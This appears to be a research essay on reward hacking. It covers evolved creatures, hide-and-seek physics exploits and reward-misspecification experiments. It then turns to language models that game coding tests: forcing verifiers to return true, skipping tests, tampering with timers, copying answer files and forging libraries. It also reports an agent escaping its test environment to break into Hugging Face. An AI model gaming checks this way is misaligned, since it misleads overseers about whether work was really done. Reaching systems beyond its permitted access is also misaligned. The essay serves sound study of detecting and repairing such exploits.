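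Several stories follow the pattern Arbital describes. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and scored them on the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air, scoring nearly ten times as high as before. In a study of mutation, Charles Ofria tried to remove every digital organism that copied itself faster than its parent, by timing each mutant in a separate test. The surviving organisms stopped copying whenever they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. He varied the inputs, and the population shifted to organisms that sped up only at random, so some still passed the test. A third measure, which compared each organism with its whole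 line of ancestors, worked. A group of physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and received one with every atom at the same point. They patched their model, received another physically impossible result, and ended the collaboration.

But many repairs in the collection worked the first time. One experiment was meant to evolve networks that learn which foods are poisonous. Food and poison always came in turn, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, and shuffling the order fixed this.

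These stories don't show how often any of this happens. The organisers asked for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and people don't submit anecdotes about uneventful runs. The list of about 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had gathered at DeepMind by 2020 has the same limitation. It includes a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, but they base this on experience and did not count cases.

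Some surprising solutions are welcome, and a designer who ruled out everything unfamiliar would lose them along with the exploits. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick on the same spectrum as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate the good surprises from the bad.

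### The car that stopped on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how exploits change as learners become more capable, which matters to a designer who hopes to catch them by testing a small learner first. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, dosing insulin and flying a plane in an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and compared each network's score on the flawed reward with its score on the true one.

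In one traffic task, a car has to join a busy road from a ramp. The true goal is mainly a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the road and one on the ramp. If the car merges, everyone slows to 28 metres a second, so the average is 28. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 drive at 30, and the average over all 21 cars is 28.6. The proxy is therefore higher when the car never moves, even though its commute never ends. Smaller networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp.

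With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five the change was sudden, with a new kind of behaviour appearing at a threshold. A designer who had trained only small networks and extended the trend would not have expected these sudden changes. Arbital describes the same danger more generally, noting that a harmful option may be unavailable to the learner throughout development and become available afterwards.

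The kind of mistake mattered. Four of the proxies measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these caused trouble. The other five measured something different from the true goal, left part of it out, or covered only part of the road, and four of these caused trouble. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the earlier arguments about missing attributes. A rough match between the proxy and the true reward offered little protection. The two tended to rise and fall together in three of the four settings where the team measured this, and some of those three still produced reward hacking.

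The team also varied capability in other ways. When they let the traffic network control acceleration in finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. This is direct but small evidence that a larger action space can do harm by itself, which bears on Patel and AJ's third claim. In the Atari game, larger networks had caused no trouble, but with longer training both rewards improved for a while and then the true reward fell.

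These experiments were small by today's standards. For the merging task, the network the team treated as a trustworthy baseline had one hidden layer of four units. The researchers also designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often an ordinary reward fails.

### Learners that can read the tests

The network driving the car receives positions and speeds but not the formula for its reward, so training can find an exploit only when the network happens to carry it out. A language model can open the test files, work out what they check and write down a plan before it acts, so it tends to try things that are likely to score.

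In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe an example from inside OpenAI, from the training of what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model. The model had to change software so that all the tests passed. In one attempt, it wrote in its reasoning that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution looked hard, then made a verification function always return true. The researchers point out that once a model has written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some tests, cheating is a more natural continuation than an honest fix.

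Two exploits spread to nearly every environment in the run. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the testing software to skip tests. Both became rare soon after engineers patched the flaws behind them. The researchers noticed the early exit at about the same time as an automated monitor, a second language model that was reading the learner's work. The monitor noticed the skipped tests before the researchers did. The learner found both exploits before either the researchers or the monitor noticed them, as Patel and AJ's first claim would predict.

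The monitor also flagged exploits that worked only on particular problems. The model wrote empty placeholder functions where the tests were thin, read expected values from the test files, recovered a reference solution from leftover compiled files, and replaced whole libraries with its own versions. OpenAI had already prevented it from editing the tests and the testing software, but on some problems the tests relied on other libraries, and the model changed those. This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, although the account does not show that the model had first tried to edit the tests. Baker and colleagues conclude that anticipating every exploit is inherently difficult.

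METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour from finished models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Its tests give no reward, so METR treats cheating on them as evidence of what a model learned in training. METR had tried out the tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating. OpenAI's o3 still exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead tampered with the timer and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. In others, it replaced either the whole evaluator or just the comparison between its answer and the correct one with code that always reported success.

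METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran with different supporting software, so the cause remains uncertain. The measured rates may also be too low, because METR's two detection methods each missed cheats that the other caught.

Trials with people would have revealed few of these flaws. METR's human testers could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. o3 could also recognize that the exploit was unwanted. When METR showed it the plan to return the precalculated answer and asked whether this matched the user's intention, o3 said no all ten times. On another task, METR added an instruction to solve the problem as intended, which made almost no difference.

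A verifier that uses a language model as a judge can fail in stranger ways. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps, such as finding which city most of the user's friends live in. For a question like that, the verifier checks only the final message to the user, and a language model judges whether it means the same as the correct answer. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fill the message with what looked like increasingly complex program code. This caused the judge to accept the message even though it contained no useful information.

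An extra check on the message's style stopped this. The team at Meta also tests its verifier by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and acknowledges that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts. But those attempts came from agents running various models, and a policy being trained against the verifier can drift towards messages unlike any of them.

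### Old kinds of exploit in new places

Designers could have anticipated at least some of these exploits. Most of the cases, including the empty placeholders, deleted answer files and doctored timers, fall into a few classes, and each class had an example before 2021.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) report a recent example in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A verifier that only checks whether the answer labels each train correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, which had been through reinforcement learning with verifiers, often gave such lists, while older models without that training never did.

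| Class of exploit | Earlier example | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the check | A program deletes the files of correct answers (Lehman and colleagues) | A program ends before all the tests have run (Baker and colleagues) |
| Using a clue the designer left by accident | Networks alternate because food and poison alternate (Lehman and colleagues) | A model recovers the reference solution from leftover files (Baker and colleagues) |
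| Doing only what the check covers | A sorting program returns an empty list (Lehman and colleagues) | A model lists trains and gives no rule (Helff and colleagues) |
| Distorting a measurement | A sleeping program uses no processor time (Lehman and colleagues) | A model interferes with the timer (METR) |
| Fooling a judge | A simulated hand hovers in front of the camera (Krakovna and colleagues) | Code-like text overwhelms the judge (Froger and colleagues) |

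A designer in 2025 could have listed every class in the left-hand column, but the particular cases were harder to foresee. OpenAI's engineers knew that a model might tamper with the tests and had blocked the obvious way of doing it, but they missed that some tests depended on other files. With the leftover reference solutions, the engineers had evidently seen the risk and tried to remove the files, but had not removed them all. Patel and AJ's phrase about paths that never occurred to the designer describes the changed libraries fairly well, but not the leftover files, which call more for careful work than for imagination.

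The distinction matters in practice because a defence can sometimes cover a whole class of exploits. Helff and colleagues took each model's answer and applied it to the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Some models had written their lists in the form of rules, saying that a train goes east if it has this particular car or that one. Renaming caught these too, although they look different from plain lists. The researchers also trained two copies of a model that differed only in the verifier. The copy trained with the ordinary verifier relied increasingly on lists, while the copy trained with renaming hardly used them.

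The check works without anyone having to foresee the disguised lists. But it depends on a task where renaming changes nothing that matters, and the study covers only puzzles of this one type. A task like "fix this bug" has no such simple transformation. People can also know about a class of exploit without knowing how far it can go. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models, in pursuit of a cybersecurity benchmark, left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

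None of these sources counts how many exploits the designers had thought of beforehand, so we can't put a percentage on the claim that the exploit is usually a surprise. Sorting the cases afterwards also makes them look more predictable than they were. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this and ask them to make allowance for the original experimenters. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the classes of exploit are mostly familiar, but people are surprised by where in a large environment the next example appears.

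### Planted flaws that training missed

The search also misses some exploits. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by EleutherAI, describes an attempt to make models learn exploits. The group, which works with open models, wrote about 750 coding problems and planted 26 kinds of flaw in the verifiers. The flaws ranged from ones a model could trigger with a particular comment to ones the best open coding models found difficult. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could, in principle, work out the flaw.

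The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and expected them to hack the reward. They let the models make either a single attempt or repeated attempts with feedback, and they varied the mixture of flaws and the training settings. The models learned to use the flaws very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the reward from the flawed verifier and the reward from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that gap came from honest but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

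This is consistent with how GRPO calculates updates. A high-scoring path can have no effect on training, even with a hint beside it, because the model hardly ever tries it.

Models that are about equally able to find exploits can differ widely in how often they use them. In a second experiment, the group skipped reinforcement learning and trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. GPT-OSS therefore used kinds of exploit that were not among its training examples even when it wasn't asked to, which is one way a learner could move from a blocked exploit to a similar one.

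EleutherAI says only that it could not produce high rates of hacking in any run it could feasibly study. The models were fairly small, and a longer run might have ended differently, since in the experiment with the trains, the reliance on lists emerged only partway through training.

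## How flaws are repaired in a robot simulator

When an exploit appears in training, someone has to notice it, find its cause and remove it. For a simulated robot, an engineer can often do this by watching a video of the trained policy, tracing any odd behavior to a reward term or an error in the physics, changing the code, then retraining and watching again. Patel and AJ's third claim depends on this process being easy, at least compared with the same work on a language model.

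### The hiders who ran away

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how simple a repair can be and how much developers may leave unrepaired. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes training two teams of simulated figures, hiders and seekers, in an arena with fixed walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The figures can move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. On each later step, the hiders earn a point if the seekers can see none of them and lose a point otherwise, while the seekers receive the opposite reward. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

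Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists four behaviours that surprised the researchers, including a rare one in which hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. This scored well because a distant hider behind a box is hard to see, and the reward did not penalise leaving the arena. The published game subtracts 10 points from players who stray too far outside an 18-metre square, which cancels ten steps of successful hiding. The simulator stores every position, so the check only has to compare coordinates with fixed limits.

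The other three surprises came from the physics.

| Exploit | What made it possible | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away with a box | The reward had no term against leaving | Added a penalty of 10 points |
| Hiders push ramps out through the outer walls | Contact physics fails at certain angles | Penalised taking objects outside, but only in a simpler version of the game |
| Seekers run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upwards | The physics engine mishandles the collision | Added no penalty for it to the published reward |
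| Seekers ride on boxes | A figure can push itself along even when it is off the floor | Left it in, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes |

Box riding, which the team called box surfing, appeared late. The hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, these strategies didn't surprise the researchers, and they suspected that no new ones would emerge. After 380 million games, the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and gliding over to the fort. This worked because the simulator applied a player's movement force even when the player wasn't touching the ground, and any box the player was gripping moved too.

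Whether box surfing needed a repair depends on the purpose of the game. The team wanted to see what strategies competition would produce, and surfing does help a seeker find the hiders. An engineer training a warehouse robot would have to remove it, since no real robot can drag along the box it is standing on. Applying the force only when the figure is touching the floor or a ramp would probably be enough to fix it.

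Checking that repair would take much longer than writing it. The standard training run took 34 hours to play the 132 million games that led to ramp locking. At that rate, surfing appears after about four days, so an engineer would have to wait at least that long to be confident that the repair had worked. This fits Benson's 2019 report for the news site Inverse, in which the lead researcher says that all the games, nearly 500 million, took less than five days with about 4,000 running in parallel. A simpler arena would not have helped, because without walls the players never got beyond ramp locking. When each side also had only one player and the starting positions were fixed, they developed only two strategies.

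In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and the team expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation period and walled them in with boxes. The rules included a one-point penalty for hiders who went too close to the outer wall after that period, which was meant to keep them near the food. When the team removed the penalty, the hiders learned the same trick with half as much training. When the team applied it throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers with a long box, which took twice as much training. Although the penalty wasn't designed to prevent the trick, this result resembles Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, because the hiders found another way to trap the seekers. Fixing the seekers to the floor during preparation would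 have been a more direct way to stop them from being pushed.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. The team had no general method for preventing this and left it to future research.

### Why each repair costs little

The whole hide-and-seek run used one program, which arranged the rooms and boxes differently in each game but kept the physics and reward the same. A single correction to the program therefore applied to all 4,000 parallel games.

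The faults were also easy to see. The researchers logged how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the players locked. Box movement rose only slightly when surfing began, so someone reading the logs could have missed it, but a figure gliding across the arena on a box is hard to overlook on video.

As with the stacked brick, a simulator gives the repaired reward exact information that a real robot would have to estimate with sensors. In *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), a simulated walking attempt ends when the robot's pelvis, hip or shoulder reaches the ground. The program calculates the feet's positions from the joint angles and looks up the height of the terrain beneath them.

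Retraining has become much faster too. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of robots and trained the policy on a single graphics processor (GPU), which avoided constantly moving data between processors. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two-legged robots with algorithms that learn from the same simulated experience more than once. Bohlinger and Peters train a neural network to predict how the robot will move, then improve the policy using its predictions. The network produces steps about 65 times faster than the physics simulator.

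| Source | Task | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Rudin and colleagues | Four-legged robot, difficult ground | Various | 12 to 120 hours |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Four-legged robot, flat ground | One GPU | Under 4 minutes |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Four-legged robot, uneven ground and stairs | One GPU | About 20 minutes |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025 | Humanoid, rough ground and pushes | One GPU | 15 minutes |
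| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground and pushes | One GPU | 2.5 minutes |
| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground and pushes | Four GPUs | 0.77 minutes |

The robots, terrain and processors differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last two times also exclude starting and compiling the program, which takes 20 seconds to about 3 minutes and can take longer than the training.

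Some faults appear only long after the policy seems finished. In an early version of the Bohlinger and Peters system, the robot sank into a crouch after about 45 minutes of training and fell in up to 61% of test attempts. The policy had been trained only with random noise added to the robot's actions, but the tests ran without noise. Bohlinger and Peters turned the noise off in half of the simulated worlds, and the problem disappeared. This was a flaw in the training method and not an exploit, but they found and fixed it in the same way.

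### Software that looks for the next failure

An engineer who watches videos sees failures only in the situations she has simulated. He and Dragan tested a method on lane changes that searches for the situation where the current reward is most likely to be wrong. It keeps a large sample of possible true rewards, each weighted by how well it explains what the designer has written so far. For each possible new traffic scene, it estimates how much the designer's answer would reduce uncertainty about the true reward.

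Suppose four equally likely rewards remain, which is two bits of uncertainty. In a scene where all four would make the car drive the same way, the designer's answer rules out none of them. If two would make the car overtake and two would make it brake, a reliable answer rules out half of them and removes one bit. The software proposes the most informative scene, the designer writes a reward that works there, and the software updates the weights. She can write a single reward for all the scenes so far or one for the new scene alone. Earlier research had found the second option easier.

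The designer still decides how the car should behave. The software searches for revealing scenes for her, and it may find a failure before the car is on the road. But it plans only one scene ahead, because planning a longer series would take too much computation.

### Language models that rewrite the reward

Other systems automate the rewriting. Eureka, from 2023, asks a language model to write a batch of reward functions as computer code, trains a policy with each, keeps the best and asks for variations on it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that this approach can get stuck, because a reward that scores poorly now may be two changes away from a very good one. Their system keeps every attempt in a tree and chooses which branch to extend with a formula that, slightly simplified, is:

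priority = past results + λ × (√(2 log(*N* + 1) ÷ *n*) + the language model's own estimate)

Here *n* is the number of times the search has tried this branch, and *N* is the number of times it has tried the branch above. The square root favours branches tried less often, and λ shrinks during the search, so the system explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. To extend a branch, the language model may add or remove a reward term, adjust the weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, reason about the sequence of changes so far, or try something deliberately different. RF-Agent outperformed earlier language-model methods on a set of 17 simulated movement and manipulation tasks.

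The search scores each reward by a separate measure of success, such as speed or the share of attempts that succeed, which somebody has to supply. This works well when the goal is easy to measure but hard to learn, like the finished brick stack. If the measure leaves something out, the search does not favor rewards that include it.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses video to find flaws in a robot's movement. In the paper's example, a four-legged robot that should trot might instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, yet still earn a high reward for moving forward. ROOT trains a policy with each candidate reward, films it from several angles and asks a model that can interpret video what is wrong with the movement. One language model then proposes a change, another criticises the proposal, and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and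 how.

The team compared ROOT with Eureka and four other methods on seven tasks. On five of them, a program measured how closely the robot's movement matched the request. The measure varies by task, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Requested movement | Eureka | Best of the four other methods | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Pace | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
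| Canter | 0.8% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Sideways crab crawl | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| Spider-like creep | 1.0% | 54.4% | 35.5% |

A video model gave ROOT an average rating of 4.14 out of 5 across all seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best of the other methods. But the same kind of model had guided ROOT's search, which may have raised its ratings. Human judges preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of direct comparisons, a smaller advantage than the model's ratings suggest.

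Automated reward writing replaces the engineer's time with computing time, so it is practical mainly where retraining is already quick. ROOT trains a policy from scratch for every candidate reward, for 20 to 30 million simulated steps in one simulator and about 98 million in another. If each training run takes 15 minutes, trying 40 rewards one after another takes ten hours. If each run took 34 hours, as it did to reach ramp locking in hide-and-seek, the same search would take eight weeks.

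### Weights that suit one algorithm

A repaired reward may work only with the algorithm the engineer tested it on. Holosoma, the open-source code that Seo and colleagues released, has separate reward weights for two algorithms, FastSAC and PPO. Bohlinger and Peters note that the weight on staying upright is ten times as large for FastSAC as for PPO. An engineer who stops a robot from falling by raising that weight may have to adjust it again after switching algorithms. Participants in the food-and-water study had the same problem with a much simpler task.

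The list of reward terms seems to carry over better than the weights. Roboticists have often used more than 20 terms, covering details such as posture and foot placement. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, added each one only when they needed it, and found that nearly the same list worked for two humanoid robots and three algorithms. A short list also leaves fewer weights to adjust after a repair. But their robots only had to walk at a given speed or copy a recorded movement. A household robot would have many more jobs, each with its own definition of success, so having one reward for the whole run would be less of an advantage. Patel and AJ allow for this by limiting their claim to current robotics.

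### When the robot leaves the simulator

A simulator is an imperfect stand-in for the real world in which a robot has to work. Seo and colleagues describe how engineers train a policy in simulation, run it on the robot, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again, repeating the cycle until the policy is reliable. They call these cycles expensive even with fast simulators, especially for humanoids.

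Engineers rarely know all the errors in a simulator, so they vary its physics during training, a technique called domain randomization. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a different ground friction, between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed it every ten seconds and added sensor noise based on measurements from the real machine. The robot's springy joints were too hard to simulate directly, so a neural network calculated their forces. Seo and colleagues also varied the robot's mass and the delay before its motors respond. A policy trained this way cannot depend on one exact value of friction, which should also rule out some physics exploits. But the policy has more to learn, and this variation had raised humanoid training time back to several hours before Seo and colleagues introduced their faster method.

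The approach can work well. Rudin and colleagues transferred their policies to a real four-legged robot, and Seo and colleagues transferred theirs to two kinds of humanoid. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports similar success on a real humanoid but attributes it partly to a mature set of randomization settings from earlier work. Bohlinger and Peters have so far tested their policies only in simulation, so their 0.77 minutes covers one step of the longer loop.

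Running the policy on a real robot can reveal flaws that the simulator cannot. A policy such as box surfing, which depends on a physics error, stops working on the real robot. A missing penalty is harder to notice, because a gait that slowly wears out the joints may look fine in a short trial.

Training on the physical robot would avoid the simulator's errors but take much longer. In one configuration that Rudin and colleagues tested, each of 1,500 updates used 98,304 steps of experience, at 50 steps per simulated second. A single robot would have to walk continuously for 34 days to collect that much, and someone would have to pick it up after each fall. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real four-legged robot to walk, using an algorithm designed to need few trials and little tuning. They warn that tuning on physical robots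 can be prohibitively expensive, and that long trial and error can damage them.

Even with He and Dragan's method, a self-driving car's reward function may need repairs after release. The method works best when the simulated scenes cover everything the car will later encounter, and it can only propose kinds of road that the simulator can represent.

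## Why repair costs more when the learner is a language model

Patel and AJ attribute the difference between robots and language models to the size of the action space, which they call "vast and complex" for language models. A rough count of the possible attempts can test that explanation.

### Counting the possible attempts

The stacking arm that Popov and colleagues trained is a convenient robot to count. Its policy sets nine speeds at each of 150 steps. The speeds are continuous, but suppose each has only ten possible levels. The number of different attempts is then

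(10^9)^150 = 10^1,350

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes 500,000 of them in one rollout. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that training tasks would soon reach about that length. The number of different rollouts is

(10^5)^500,000 = 10^2,500,000

The second number is far larger, but no training run covers more than a tiny fraction of either. Popov and colleagues trained the arm in fewer than 10 million steps, or about 67,000 full-length attempts, and Together AI's bug-fixing run made about 102,000 attempts.

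The count also ranks some tasks wrongly. A 270-token answer to an arithmetic problem has 10^1,350 possible versions, the same number as the arm has possible attempts. But if the model has no tools and a program compares its final number with the correct one, the model can exploit almost nothing except mistakes in that program. Size may still matter a little, since Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall when they gave a simulated car finer control of its acceleration, but it doesn't explain why only some learners can tamper with their own grading.

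### What the actions can reach

A bigger reason repair is harder with language models is how much their actions can read or change. A learner that controls a simulated robot arm by setting nine speeds can move only the arm and whatever it touches. Unless the simulator has a serious bug, no combination of speeds lets it read or change the reward formula. A language model that fixes bugs works on a computer, and the tests, the software that runs them and sometimes the correct answer are on the same computer or one it can reach over the network.

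*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding models that had 731 public tasks from 11 software projects. The original version ran the tests in the container that the model had just used. It restored the test files first, but not the programs that run them, so a script that fixed nothing and replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" got full marks. Some models did a subtler version of this, forging a software library that a task needed when they could not download it. The tests passed in the model's own container but failed when the team applied the model's patch to a clean copy. With network access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was working on.

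*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's models behaved similarly during training. They exploited recently published security flaws in parts of the Linux operating system and got answers from servers that supply software packages.

What a learner can access also explains some older cases. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing software, contained no language model, but it deleted the files of correct answers because its candidate programs could access them.

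In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) changed what 13 language models could access without changing their action space. One task required the model to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precalculated answers that only the grader needed, and copied it. After Thaman removed the folder containing that file from the container, o3 solved the task honestly, even though it could still run any command. Across the benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut the share of runs with an exploit from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success rate. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may find exploits that the changes don't prevent.

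Restricting a model's access can also make a task much harder. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model has to work out how the parts of an industrial robot fit together. Three models had instead downloaded a published description of the robot. With the outside network blocked, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. Access can be restricted even less for a bug-fixing model, which needs a command line and the project's files to do its job.

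Many exploits require no unusual access. In the date example, the model puts its table of expected answers in a file it is allowed to edit. The exploit works because the task's tests check too few dates, so somebody has to improve those particular tests.

### One verifier per task

Nearly seven months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) returned to the subject in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. They also describe an automated pipeline for making such tasks. It starts with about 450,000 changes that developers proposed to real projects. It keeps a change only if it comes with tests, at least one test fails before the change, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. That leaves 21,336 tasks.

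These filters confirm that the developers' own solution passes but don't check that wrong solutions fail, so they let through tasks with weak tests. There may be thousands of these tasks, each with tests that are weak in a different way.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek team could change all 4,000 parallel games by correcting one program. A coding run has no single program of that kind. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which DeepSeek runs its training environments, where each task may need its own project files, library versions, services and scoring scripts. A unit of about 160 machines starts some 3 million of these environments a day. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that a simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one.

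When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they fixed the common grading code, cut off the network and removed the projects' later history. These shared repairs improved every task at once, much as a correction to a simulator would, and were enough for 251 tasks. The team repaired or discarded the other 480 tasks (66% of the total) individually. That figure overstates the number of separate problems, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often in the same way, such as telling a script to run only the relevant tests.

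### Finding wrong patches that pass

Anyone watching the hide-and-seek videos could see that something was wrong when a figure glided along on a box. A language model's incorrect patch is harder to spot because it looks like any other patch and passes its tests.

Careful review before release still misses many defects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that people and language models had reviewed and tested for exploits, and found defects in 28. In 57% of these, the instructions and the tests disagreed. For instance, one verifier required the model to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 43%, the task had broken since its release because a software package or website had changed, so even a good repair may need another check later. Many of the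 defects made correct solutions fail. After repairs to the verifiers, the pass rate on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the opposite error, tests that accept wrong patches. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that human reviewers had screened. A language model acting as the attacker received the bug report, the tests that a fix should pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches in which the attacker was fairly confident and excluded any that copied the reference solution. For each remaining patch that passed, a second model wrote a short program that tried 6 to 12 inputs on both the patched code and the reference solution.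 A task counted as exploitable if any of these patches gave a different result from the reference.

| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference solution | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference solution | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. When it saw part of the solution, it exploited 28 or 29 tasks in each run and 35 different tasks across the runs, compared with 11 for the older model. A set of tasks that passes an audit today may therefore fail one next year, even if nobody changes the tests.

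Some of the exploits were blatant. One patch checked whether either of two named tests was calling it, and behaved correctly only if one was. Another handled a kind of binary data by always returning the word "memoryview", which was the content the test used.

The percentages need some care because the 49 tasks come from only two projects. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid fix, so the right-hand column is safer to rely on. A model in training doesn't see part of the reference solution, so the bottom row is closer to its situation.

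The bottom row also shows why an audit has to compare patches with the reference solution. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see that solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference solution. If a bug needs only a small fix, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass.

An engineer also cannot identify the weak tasks from their pass rates. Rajan compared results from 134 coding systems and found that they solved the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was nearly the same for tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests by any means, honest or not.

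Rajan then examined attempts that researchers had already used as training data. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, learned by imitating 5,016 attempts that its developers had kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference solutions, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes and the rest as harmless or unclear.

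| Training data | Patches checked | Wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, used for SWE-agent-LM-32B | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, from NVIDIA | 384 | 2.3% |

One of the wrong fixes recognised the random numbers that the test used and looked up the answers in a table. Another dropped security checks from a login service. But seven of the nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's data were incomplete or broke something else, and showed no sign of a trick. The tests rewarded all of them equally. Language models judged which fixes were wrong in every case, and a second model's review of the first data set suggests the rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%.

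### Checking that a repair works

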